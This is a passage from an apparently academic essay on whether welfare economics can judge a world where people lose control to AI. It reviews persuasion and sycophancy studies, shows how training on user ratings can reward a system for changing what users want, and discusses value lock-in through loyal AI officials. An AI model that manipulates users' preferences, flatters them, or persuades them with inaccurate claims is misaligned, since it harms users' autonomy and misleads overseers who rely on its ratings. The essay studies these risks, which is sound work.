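Von Weizsäcker welcomes something similar. He argues that people's resistance to change leads democratic majorities to vote for stagnation, and he praises entrepreneurs who introduce things that most people would have rejected beforehand and come to like afterwards. But he is thinking of new products, which individuals can usually decline to buy, whereas the residents of A couldn't decline B. In a later paper, *The Normative Co-Evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy* (2017), he argues that a market economy needs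 deliberative democracy to be legitimate. He would therefore have grounds to reject B, where people no longer decide anything. Those grounds are not part of V, however, and using them to overrule V would give democracy more weight than the ranking does.

Vanberg suggests giving up the search for a single ranking. If what matters is that people choose for themselves, economists don't need to know which state is better or whether preferences are adaptive. This standard would protect the residents of A from having B forced on them, but it wouldn't protect them from the four steps, because they choose each one. A believer in free choice could object only to the last step or two, because those steps leave people with little or nothing to choose.

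### Do people stop wanting control they have lost?

The result of the four-step example depends on how far people adapt, and the fall in β from 1.5 to 0.3 is invented. If β fell only to 1.2, the losses from a very gradual move would still add up to about 1.35, more than the 1.10 that B offers, and no series of approved steps would lead to B.

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, is the most relevant collection of evidence. It uses studies of people who already live without paid work to examine how people might fare if AI made such work scarce or unnecessary. These studies measure well-being, not preferences. Someone in B can feel fine and still want control back, or feel miserable and no longer want it.

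People's well-being adapts badly to job loss. Unemployment lowers their life satisfaction and mental health by more than the lost income can explain, and the harm grows the longer they are out of work. Some studies that followed people over time found that the harm persisted after they found new work. A recent American study disputes this, but a later German one used the same methods and still found effects at least five years after people were back at work. In Denmark, which has a generous welfare state, mortality was 79 percent higher in the year people lost their jobs through a plant closure, and still 11 percent higher twenty years later.

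This is weaker evidence about β than it seems. People who lose their jobs also lose status and routine, so it is unclear how much of the harm comes from losing control. In addition, statisticians count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so anyone whose preferences had adapted so far that they no longer wanted a job would stop looking and drop out of the group.

Studies of disability avoid this last problem, because people cannot choose to stop being disabled. Richard Lucas (2007) followed people in Germany and Britain who became disabled, and found that their life satisfaction fell and recovered little in the following years. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008), also using British data, found that people recovered roughly half of the initial drop after moderate disability and about 30 percent after severe disability. Disability takes away some control over daily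 life, but it also brings pain and expense, so these figures are only a rough guide to how people adapt to having less control.

Other findings in the review suggest that people might adapt more easily in B. In a British study, unemployment did less harm to people whose partners, other household members or others of their sex in the region were also out of work. In a German study, unemployed people's life satisfaction rose significantly when they reached retirement age, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. Chan and colleagues conclude that much of the harm of unemployment comes from breaking a social norm. In B, everyone loses control together, so nobody would feel inferior to their neighbours for lacking it.

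It also matters whether people choose the change. Between 20 and 30 percent of retired people say they were forced to retire, and they report worse physical and mental health than those who retired voluntarily, even after researchers account for income and earlier health. People who reached B through four steps they had approved might therefore be more content than people who had B imposed on them. The critic sees this as part of the danger, because with less unhappiness, people would have less warning that something was wrong.

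The Gulf states come closer to B, because their citizens have long had secure, well-paid public jobs but little political power. Surveys in Arab countries find that public employees are happier than private-sector employees. But when oil prices fell in the 2010s and governments cut subsidies, people protested, and the authorities often responded with repression. The protests may mean that people had wanted a say all along, or that they began to want one when the benefits shrank. If the second is true, β may be low in B only while its rulers remain generous.

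None of these studies asked people what they would pay to get control back, both before and after they had adapted to losing it. Researchers could come closer by repeating the survey on the value of free elections in countries that have recently lost them, and again ten years later. They would have to allow for people being afraid to answer honestly.

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how relying on AI might lead people to stop wanting control. It uses the term "preference inversion" for a state in which a person prefers to keep delegating a task to AI, can no longer do it adequately herself, and ignores or denies that she has lost anything. It treats the preference for delegating as efficient if the other two conditions are absent. The resident of B who knows what she gave up and doesn't want it back would not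 be a case of preference inversion.

Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that this model is untested. They mainly cite evidence about skills, such as a study in which doctors found fewer precancerous growths in unaided colonoscopies after some months of working with AI. They call this evidence suggestive but not conclusive, and it doesn't show that the doctors came to want less control.

Their most distinctive prediction is that skills hold up for a long time as people delegate more, then decline sharply past a threshold. If the weight on control behaved the same way, the four steps might fail. Suppose β stayed at 1.5 until people had lost half their control. At the second step, they would gain 0.313 from consumption and lose 0.375 from control, so they would refuse and keep three quarters of their control. To get them past that point, the rulers would have to offer about 214 units instead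 of 201. After that, β would fall, and people would give up the rest of their control for very little.

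## AI systems that change what people want

Nobody set out to change anyone's preferences in the four steps from A to B. But a company or a government can also gain from lowering β, the weight people put on control, because people who don't want control are easier to please. Long before AI systems could shape what people want, economists disagreed about producers who shape the wants they serve.

### Producers who create wants

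John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that producers in rich countries create many of the wants they satisfy, and that they do this mostly through advertising and salesmanship. He called this the dependence effect. If people want a product only because someone makes and promotes it, their buying it is poor evidence that it makes them better off.

Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He agreed that people learn most of what they want from others. Hardly anyone would want novels or symphonies if nobody had written any, but it doesn't follow that literature and music are unimportant. He also denied that any producer can determine what people want. Each producer tries to influence people's wants, but so do rival producers, families, schools and neighbours.

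Hayek's point about music applies equally to control. The residents of A learned to value self-government from their parents and teachers, but that doesn't make their wish for it less real. But his point about rivals would no longer hold if most people took advice on most things from the same two or three AI systems.

Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman found a way to judge some cases without deciding which wants are genuine. In *Advertising and Welfare* (1978), they compared outcomes first by the tastes people had before an advertising campaign, and then by the tastes they had after it. When both comparisons favour the same outcome, an economist can recommend it whichever tastes she trusts. They concluded that a monopolist whose advertising raises its price advertises too much, even by the tastes the advertising creates. At the level that maximises profit, the last pound spent on advertising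 brings in a pound after production costs. Part of that pound comes from charging more for goods people would have bought anyway, so the firm gains that part at its customers' expense. The last pound therefore adds less than a pound to total welfare.

Suppose an AI system moves people from A to B and lowers their β from 1.5 to 0.3. They are then worse off by their old preferences and better off by their new ones, so the test is inconclusive. Both sets of preferences would give the same result only if the world without control offered less than about 135 units or more than about 448.

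### When people rate the system that changed them

An advertiser has to make people want something enough to spend money on it that they could spend elsewhere. An AI system trained on approval needs only a good rating. People give up nothing to provide one, and the raters are the same people the system has been talking to. It could earn good ratings by serving them better or by changing what they want. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that such a system can become very effective at satisfying wants it helps to create, so people's choices stop being independent evidence of their welfare.

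Developers train language models partly on approval. Human raters compare pairs of responses, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept that this works well when a rater can immediately judge success, as when checking whether code works. It works less well for advice about relationships or hard decisions, where what people like to hear often differs from what helps them.

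Training an AI system on user ratings can reward it for changing what users want. Suppose a user gives a system 0.6 when it serves her present preferences as well as it can, and 0.9 when it first changes her preferences and then serves the new ones. By her old preferences, the second outcome is worth only 0.4. Training favours the second course because it gets the higher rating, and the 0.4 appears nowhere in the data. Nobody at the company has to intend this, and the system needs no concept of manipulation. Some responses happen to shift what people want, those responses earn higher ratings, and training makes them more common.

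The same three numbers could come from a student with a good teacher. A student who wants to play pop songs might rate a year of them at 0.6 and a year of Bach at 0.4, then come to love Bach and rate that year at 0.9. Preference manipulation means changing what someone wants to serve one's own objective, using a method that person would not accept if they knew about it. The ratings contain no information about the objective or the method, so they can't be used to distinguish teaching from manipulation.

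Changing what someone wants usually takes time, so it raises a system's total rating only if training counts enough later ratings. Suppose a user rates the conversation that changes her at 0.1 and each later one at 0.9, but would rate every conversation at 0.6 if the system served the preferences she already has. Over two conversations, her ratings total 1.0 if the system changes her and 1.2 if it doesn't. Over three, they total 1.9 and 1.8. A developer might therefore train only on single conversations to remove the incentive to change users, but that rewards flattery and clickbait, which please users at first and harm them later.

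Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer an optional mode in which they judge the system by delayed outcomes, such as how much users regret a decision. This would probably reduce flattery, but it would not remove the incentive to change people, since a person can stop regretting a decision either because it turned out well or because the system has changed what she regrets.

### Initial, final and current preferences

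Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal framework for this problem. Ordinary models of AI decision-making give the person one fixed reward function, which scores whatever the system does. In their framework, the person's reward function R depends on a cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action a the system takes can change both the world s and the person's θ. A developer then has to choose which θ scores each step from time 0 to the end of the period, H:

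- by initial preferences, the system maximises the sum of R(s, a; θ₀)
- by current preferences, it maximises the sum of R(s, a; θₜ), where θₜ is her state at each step
- by final preferences, it maximises the sum of R(s, a; θ_H)

Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to love them if a system showed him some. He scores being shown one at −100 in his original state and at +100 once he believes in them.

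If the system is scored by Bob's current preferences at each step, it loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, so converting him yields a net gain from the third step on. Recommender systems trained on clicks come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. If the system is scored by his final preferences, converting him yields a net gain even with only one step, because the converted Bob approves of everything the system did. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human ratings resembles this second objective, since raters judge a response after reading it.

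Scoring by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he starts out believing in them, the system will keep him a believer, and if he changes his mind on his own, it will convert him back. Serving people's initial preferences can also make them miserable. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there at −10 a step.

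A system that counted people's initial preferences would defend their control in world A, but in world B, where people's β had already fallen to 0.3, it would try to stop them from wanting control back.

Whether a system that counts final preferences would move people from A to B depends on whether people enjoy having control or only suffer from lacking it. Economists could not settle this from choice data. If people enjoy control, A scores higher and the system has no reason to move them. B scores higher if they only suffer from lacking control, which gives the system a reason to change what they want and move them. A developer who trains on ratings settles the question by adopting whichever scale people use when they rate their lives. People probably give few points for things they take for granted, in which case the ratings would favour B.

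Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either rewards influence people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious, which they call ParetoUD, extends the idea behind Dixit and Norman's test. It allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing, under every set of preferences they could come to have. In the case with the ratings, changing the person fails this test because 0.4 is less than 0.6. But doing nothing is also the only policy that passes in Bob's case. A system that followed the rule would preserve whichever world already existed, leaving the residents of A in A and the residents of B in B, because people with a β of 1.5 and people with a β of 0.3 disagree about moving in either direction.

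### Evidence from persuasion, flattery and everyday use

These models show what a system could gain by changing people, but not whether AI systems can do it. The strongest evidence that they can comes from persuasion experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table gives the average shift compared with the control group.

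| Persuader | Shift in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the proposals themselves, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the human persuaders did reliably better than the AI systems, which seem to have won by writing more. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Inaccurate claims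 worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. A single conversation thus has little lasting effect. People who talk to an AI every day might be affected much more, but no experiment here repeated the persuasion for months. The AI systems were also instructed to persuade,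 so the study shows what they can do when asked, but not what training on approval leads them to do.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) study the effects of approval more directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first tested 11 models on posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models' answers contradicted that judgment in 51 percent of cases. Then 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering AI or one that could disagree with them. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

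The same thing happens in the made-up case, where the conversation that shifts a person's judgement also gets the better rating. But the experiment compared two AI systems with each other, so part of the gap may come from the critical one talking people out of their original view. Also, "dependence" here means that people said they would come back, and nobody observed whether they did.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, ran an automated, privacy-preserving analysis of 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They looked for conversations that might leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't authentically their own, or with actions at odds with their values. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand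 conversations. In one recurring pattern, people asked Claude to write romantic messages for them word for word, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and apparently sent them unchanged.

Among the conversations users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of human preferences, of the sort developers use in training, that was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes scored the riskier response higher too. So the incentive in the made-up case seems to exist in practice, though the ratings come only from people who chose to give them. Risky conversations also became more common in this feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not identify why.

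Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". A welfarist could then say that the assistant is giving people what they already wanted. Their notion of disempowerment also differs from a lack of control. A well-informed resident of B who acts on her own values in private life would not count as disempowered under their definition, even though she has no say in how her society is run.

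### Changed beliefs, changed habits and a changed β

AI systems could lead people to give up control in three ways, and only one of them undermines the claim that people's preferences already reflect the value of control.

AI systems could change what people believe. Suppose a resident of A has a β of 1.5, and an AI system convinces her that B offers 500 units when it actually offers 300. She expects a utility of 6.21 in B, compared with 6.11 in A, and votes to move. Her β hasn't changed. A welfarist who knows that B offers 300 units can work out that moving would make her worse off by 0.40 and advise against it.

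AI systems could also change a person's habits. She might let an assistant decide everything because checking its decisions has become tedious, even though she cares about control as much as before. An economist who inferred β from her behaviour would underestimate it, but could find the mistake by asking her or by making it easy for her to take decisions back.

AI systems could also lower β itself. Suppose it falls to 0.3. She knows exactly what B offers and could easily take her decisions back, but she no longer wants to. A measure based on her preferences now ranks B first, and the economist has no false belief or bad habit to correct.

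Researchers have clearly shown that AI can change beliefs and opinions. An opinion about a policy combines beliefs about its effects with views about what matters. Hackenburg and colleagues did not separate the two, but the importance of factual claims in their results suggests that much of the change in opinion came from changes in belief. The evidence that AI changes habits is weaker. Sharma and colleagues describe people who repeatedly returned for instructions, but this doesn't show that the AI caused them to return. They also found users who acted on conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed, and others who regretted sending messages it had drafted, one of whom wrote "it wasn't me". They report no case in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted, although a single transcript would rarely reveal this.

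No study here shows that using AI lowers the value people place on control. Researchers could test this by giving a randomly chosen group an AI assistant for a year and measuring what they would pay for control before the year, during it and some months after. They could use the quiz bets from the control premium experiment to measure this for personal matters, and the survey on free elections to measure it for control over society.

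### Manipulation as an externality

Few welfarists would defend B on the ground that an AI system had talked people into liking it. Most would treat manipulation as an externality and have the government tax or forbid it. Perrier develops this answer in two single-author theoretical preprints, neither of which contains data.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, starts from the first welfare theorem, which is the basis for much of economists' confidence in markets. It holds that under certain conditions, when markets clear, no rearrangement could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The proof is by contradiction. If such a rearrangement existed, anyone who gained from it could not have afforded her new bundle at market prices, or she would have bought it already. Nobody else's new bundle could be cheaper than the old one, or that person could have bought something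 better too. All the new bundles together would then cost more than the old ones. But the economy is already producing the most valuable output it can at those prices, so the rearrangement is impossible.

The proof uses the same preferences to explain what people bought and to judge whether they are better off. If a firm changes someone's preferences without paying for it, her purchases may no longer be the best ones by the standard the economist uses. Perrier therefore lets welfare depend on people's rights and institutions as well as on consumption, and adds conditions to the usual ones:

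- The rules settle before trading begins whose welfare counts, including whether any AI system's does.
- Every right that matters to people has a price, an assigned holder or legal protection.
- An AI system that acts for someone serves that person's welfare, or the price of using it includes the cost of the difference.
- Nobody can change another person's autonomy, beliefs or preferences without paying compensation or being subject to regulation.
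- Buyers can verify the quality and origin of what they buy, and someone is liable for it.

The old proof still works if these and the usual assumptions hold. If any of them fails, the market may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

The condition on AI systems that act for people may be hard to meet. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider systems that shop on people's behalf. If the systems' mistakes were independent and cancelled out in a large market, prices would still reflect what people want. If many systems shared a bias or a third party manipulated them, prices might not. An economist who used market data to put a price on manipulation would then be working with distorted prices.

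Perrier's remedy for manipulation is a corrective price or a regulation that takes account of how the manipulation affects the victim's welfare. To set that price, someone has to decide whether to measure the effect by her old preferences or her new ones. In the made-up case, changing the person leaves her 0.2 worse off by her old preferences, but she may well be better off by her new ones. In the example of the two worlds, people with a β of 1.5 need another 148 units in B to be as well off as in A, so the manipulator would owe each of them 148. Once their β has fallen to 0.3, they would be as well off in B as in A even with 165 fewer units, so the manipulator would owe them nothing. Perrier gives each person a single welfare function, which assumes that somebody has already made this choice.

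The other paper, *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026), is more explicit about timing. It concerns the second welfare theorem, which holds that, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then leaving the rest to markets. *Post-AGI Economies* defines a manipulation externality as an action by which one party changes the process that forms another's preferences, altering which of the options she can afford she prefers. The action counts only if nobody anticipated, priced, compensated or regulated the change. A person's own learning and public information are exempt.

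On the plan's first date, the government announces prices, transfers and rights based on people's preferences at that time. It makes the transfers on the second date, and people trade on the third. Nobody may manipulate those preferences between the transfers and the trading. Perrier concludes that institutions have to set up several things beforehand, including rules on whose welfare counts, a period in which manipulation is forbidden, and ways to verify compliance.

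This answer protects people's preferences only after someone has recorded them. Suppose A and B are the only possible worlds. If β is 1.5 when the government announces its plan, everyone prefers A, so A is efficient. If an AI system has already lowered β to 0.3, everyone prefers B, so B is efficient. The theorem holds in both cases. For the answer to protect control, it has to use preferences from before the manipulation, and economists have to know when the manipulation happened.

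Fixing preferences isn't always enough, because some rights are what Perrier calls non-fungible, meaning that no change in goods could leave a person exactly as well off without them. Control is fungible if utility is logarithmic, but non-fungible if utility is −1/c and β is large enough. In that case, the government has to protect control directly.

Perrier also considers the objection that preferences already include autonomy, and accepts it as long as preferences are stable, informed and free of manipulation. Autonomy could then be one more thing people want, as β is in the running example. When those conditions fail, Perrier holds that satisfying a preference that someone else induced is less good for a person than satisfying one she formed herself. If she cares how her preferences were formed, a welfarist can count that concern along with her other preferences. If she doesn't care, Perrier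 is giving her autonomy a value that she doesn't, which amounts to adding a separate term for agency.

A ban would avoid the need to calculate a price, but lawmakers would have to distinguish manipulation from information. That is hard if AI systems persuade mostly by supplying large numbers of factual claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues found. A law against deception would cover the false claims, but AI systems would keep most of their persuasive advantage when their claims were true. The experiment also suggests a cruder rule, limiting AI systems to the length and speed of human messages, which wouldn't require lawmakers to decide whose preferences are right. Lawmakers could apply this limit to political campaigning or fundraising by AI and still let people get long, fast answers to their own questions. The limit would not stop an assistant from changing its users slowly, over years of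 short conversations.

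## Preferences of people born after values are locked in

An adult whose AI assistant slowly changes what she wants had different preferences before, which an economist could have recorded. But her grandchildren may grow up in world B and learn from childhood to care little about control, in which case an economist would have no earlier preferences to refer to.

People will face this problem only if values are locked in. Nobody has seen AI make a society's values permanent, so every account of how it could happen is a forecast or an argument.

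### How lock-in could fix what people want

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI systems that can do research could produce a century of technological progress within a decade, and that some of the new technologies could help a group make its values permanent. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who may desert them, but a regime with AI soldiers and officials could store a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. They compare the stored model to scriptures and constitutions, which have helped institutions survive for centuries partly because people can copy them unchanged.

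Later readers of a constitution can interpret it in new ways. A stored AI system might prevent this, since officials could ask it what the founders meant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that an institution built on such systems, and backed by most of the world's economic and military power, could pursue the same goals for millions of years.

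MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss binding commitments. Two countries could place their automated armies under a treaty that neither could break, even if both came to regret it. A world government would make lock-in even easier, because no rival state could overthrow it.

People could live under institutions like these and hate them, so rulers would need other methods to lock in preferences as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advances in neuroscience, psychology or brain-computer interfaces might let people choose their own preferences and those of later generations. Their example is a religious believer who makes himself much less likely to lose his faith, and then changes his children's beliefs too.

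Rulers might not need such exotic methods. Zwarthoed (2015), in *Cheap Preferences and Intergenerational Justice*, points out that each generation already has much control over what the next one wants, through schools, parents, television, advertising and friends. A government whose AI systems taught children, chose their entertainment and kept them company would control most of these influences at once.

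It's unclear how well this would work. The experiments on AI persuasion tested adults in single conversations, and most of the effect faded within months. East Germany's government ran the schools for forty years, yet most voters in the first free election, in 1990, chose parties that wanted to unite with the West. But East Germans could watch West German television, and people in B would have no other society to look at. The outcome also wouldn't have to be planned by anyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes value lock-in among the risks that can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

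### Whose preferences decide

Suppose present people have a β of 1.5, people who grow up in B will have a β of 0.3, and someone has to decide now whether B should come about. The people of B can't vote on this or pay to influence it. An economist who wants to rely on preferences could use those of present people, those of the people of B, or only the rankings that both groups share.

| Judge | World A | World B | Verdict |
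|---|---|---|---|
| Present people | 6.11 | 5.70 | A |
| People who grow up in B | 4.91 | 5.70 | B |
| Only rankings both groups share | – | – | None |

Only people alive now can act, but they will be dead for almost all of the period they are deciding about. Deferring to their preferences also looks worse if we imagine earlier generations in their place. Most Europeans in 1700 would have rejected votes for women and full religious freedom, and few people now think those Europeans' preferences should have decided the matter.

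Economists usually ask the people who have to live with a policy, which is a reason to ask the people of B. But those people approve of B because of preferences that B's institutions produced, and its rulers could have produced others. People with a β of 0.3 prefer a world without control to A if it offers more than about 135 units. If their upbringing lowered β to 0, anything above 100 would be enough. If it lowered β to −0.5, they would dislike having to make decisions, and anything above about 61 would be enough. The rulers could then make their people poorer than the residents of A and still keep their people's approval.

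Zwarthoed describes the same problem with natural resources. A person has cheap preferences if she needs fewer resources than others to be equally well off. If only subjective well-being matters and resources are scarce, a generation may give its children cheap preferences, and may even have a duty to. It could then use up most of the resources itself. She quotes Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where people are happy because "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get".

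Regular votes would not protect people born after the lock-in. Gosseries and Meyer, in *Intergenerational Justice and Its Challenges*, describe an eighteenth-century dispute over whether one generation may bind the next with a constitution. Thomas Jefferson thought that constitutions should expire after a fixed time, because later generations had not consented to them. His remedy works only if people might vote no, but in B each generation would compare 5.70 with 4.91 and ratify the constitution again.

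An economist who accepts only rankings that both groups share avoids choosing between them, but like Dixit and Norman's test, her rule doesn't rank A and B. In practice this isn't neutral, because it leaves the decision to whoever has the power to bring B about, and the people of B will then see no reason to reverse it.

### When no earlier preference exists

Someone who adapts to losing control ranked things differently before she adapted, and could have objected to the change. A critic of B can defend that earlier ranking. Von Weizsäcker's ranking also relies on people who live through each step and approve of the next one. A person who grows up in B has not given anything up or approved any steps.

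The remedies for manipulation don't fit her case either. Compensation based on people's earlier preferences would give her nothing, because she never had any. If her rulers manipulated her by shaping her preferences as a child, parents in A do the same when they teach their children to value self-government before the children can agree to it. Zwarthoed argues that educators can't avoid shaping preferences, and that "continuing as usual" is an arbitrary baseline. So shaping children's preferences can't be what is wrong with B, or it would be equally wrong in A.

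Which people come to exist depends on who has children together and when, and moving to B would change both for almost everyone. After a few generations, A and B would probably have no residents in common. A resident of B can't complain that she would have been better off in A, because in A she would never have existed. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

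If different people live in A and B, nobody is better off in one than in the other. This weakens the complaint that lock-in harms future people, but it also weakens the main argument against a separate agency term. That argument relies on Kaplow and Shavell's theorem, which compares states with the same n people in them. The Pareto principle can't rank A and B for future generations, so a planner who adds 1.0 for control and chooses A on their behalf overrules no one. But if she used the same term to choose between two policies for people who would exist either way, she could still make all of them worse off.

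Gosseries and Meyer summarise two ways philosophers have proposed to keep the idea that people can wrong their descendants. Lukas Meyer and Dominic Roser would say that we harm a future person if we cause her to live below some threshold, even if she would otherwise not have existed. Rahul Kumar would say that we can wrong people without harming them, if we act on principles that they could reasonably reject. Neither proposal lets us condemn B on the basis of its residents' preferences. At 300 units, the residents fall below a threshold only if it includes control, and they could reject the founders' principles only for a reason they don't feel themselves.

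Parfit suggested that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome whose people are worse off is worse, even if they are different people. A welfarist can accept this, but it requires a common scale for people with different preferences. World A still scores higher if people enjoy having control, and world B if they only suffer from lacking it. Economists couldn't tell from choices which is true when the same people lived in both worlds, and it's no easier with different people.

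### An earlier dispute about plastic trees

Environmental planners argued about a similar case after officials in Los Angeles put plastic trees along a boulevard. Martin Krieger, in *What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?* (1973), thought there was very little wrong with them. He argued that people learn to value rare natural places, so they could also learn to enjoy artificial ones. He also wanted planners to ask who benefits from money spent on preserving nature, since poor people might gain more from other projects.

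The lawyer Laurence Tribe replied in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees* (1974) that human wants should not be the final standard for environmental policy, because a society's choices about its surroundings also help form what its members want. He also thought that people who described their sense of obligation towards nature as one more human want would distort that obligation, and might eventually stop feeling it.

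Krieger's argument works well against someone who thinks that only the love of forests is natural and the love of plastic is artificial, because people learn both. It works less well as a guide to policy. If a planner can teach people to like whatever she builds, their wants alone give her no reason to build one thing instead of another, so she will build whatever is cheapest. Tribe saw this problem, but his solution was to recognise obligations that don't depend on human wants, which a welfarist can't accept. In comparing the two worlds, his solution would amount to adding a separate term for agency.

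Losing control is also harder to reverse than losing trees. People who grow up with plastic trees may read about forests, change their minds and vote to plant one. If people who grow up without control decide they want it, they can't vote to get it back.

### Creating wants in order to satisfy them

If upbringing determines what people want, a welfarist has to say whether it is good to create a want and then satisfy it. On the total view, every satisfied preference makes a world better, even one created in order to be satisfied. Fehige (1998) argues instead, in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, that having a satisfied preference is, other things being equal, exactly as good as not having the preference at all. He calls this view antifrustrationism because it implies that only frustrated preferences can affect the value of a world.

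In his best-known example, someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives a woman named Kate a pill that makes her wish the tree were red. Her wish is now satisfied, but she seems no better off.

On the total view, A's residents benefit from having a strong, satisfied wish for control. It adds 1.5 to their score, bringing it to 6.11, compared with 5.70 for B's residents. The total view therefore favours raising children to want control and then giving it to them. But B's rulers could use the same method to do for a whole population what the pill did for Kate. If they raised children to want to live under AI rule, and that wish had a weight of 2, B's residents would score 7.70.

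Fehige's view gives them no credit for this. To apply it to A and B, we also have to treat consumption as a want that can be satisfied to different degrees. Suppose people want a certain number of units, consuming more adds nothing, and a shortfall counts against a world by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the amount wanted to the amount consumed. If people in A want 300 units and consume 100, their frustration is ln 3, or 1.10. People in B have all the consumption they want but lack control, which counts against B by their β.

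| What people want | World A | World B | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 units; β in B is 0.3 | −1.10 | −0.30 | B |
| 120 units; β in B is 0.3 | −0.18 | −0.30 | A |
| 120 units; β in B is 0 | −0.18 | 0 | B |

If people don't want much more than A provides, most of B's wealth stops mattering, which helps A. The last row helps the rulers of B. Fehige's view treats someone who has never wanted control as no worse off, in that respect, than someone who wants it and has it. So the rulers can't gain by creating wants, but they can gain by making sure that children never come to want control.

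His view also implies that no world can be better than an empty one, because satisfied preferences add nothing and frustrated ones make a world worse. Many people reject this. A welfarist who adopts antifrustrationism to deal with Kate's pill has to accept it or explain why it doesn't follow. Neither view gives her a dependable reason to prefer A, because under both the rulers can change the result by choosing what to teach.

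### Preferring a life and loving it

In *Preference Formation and Intergenerational Justice* (2009), Krister Bykvist looks for a way to compare lives when policy determines what people will want. He sets aside the non-identity problem by assuming that the same people will exist whatever we do. Even then, as Gosseries and Meyer summarise his argument, we can't just ask which outcome people will prefer, because their preferences may depend on the outcome. One could instead collect the preferences people would have in each outcome and satisfy the strongest. In the running example, people in A would prefer A by 0.40 and people in B would prefer B by 0.80, so this rule selects B.

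Bykvist objects that the rule ignores whether people like their lives at all. One could measure their attitudes on a scale where positive numbers mean they love a life and negative numbers mean they hate it.

| | Attitude to life in A | Attitude to life in B | Strength of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who grow up in A | +5.0 | +4.6 | 0.4 for A |
| People who grow up in B | −1.8 | −1.0 | 0.8 for B |

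These invented numbers fit the preferences in the running example. The strongest preference is for B over A, even though everyone would hate their lives in B and love them in A. Bykvist concludes that we should compare how much a person would favour her life if she lived in A with how much she would favour it if she lived in B. In this example, A comes out better, at 5.0 to −1.0.

This is an improvement, and researchers could in principle measure these attitudes with surveys. But rulers who can lower β can probably also raise children to love their lives. Bykvist recognises the general problem that, on any theory of this kind, one can satisfy people by changing either the world or their desires. He responds by counting only attitudes towards things that merit concern.

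His condition would exclude people whose happiness consisted mainly in adoring their rulers. It may not exclude most residents of B, who could have little interest in politics but love their friends, music and gardens, which all merit concern. To find fault with their lives, an economist would have to add that control merits concern too, and that people are worse off without it even if they don't miss it. She would then be giving control a value that doesn't come from their preferences.

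### What present people want for their descendants

Welfarists can reply that present people care about their descendants' freedom. If so, people whose preferences nobody has locked in have this concern now, and a welfare measure should already include it. Gosseries and Meyer report that Janna Thompson calls such concerns lifetime-transcending interests. People care about what will happen to their grandchildren, reputations and projects after they die, and Thompson argues that these interests give life meaning and create legitimate demands on later generations.

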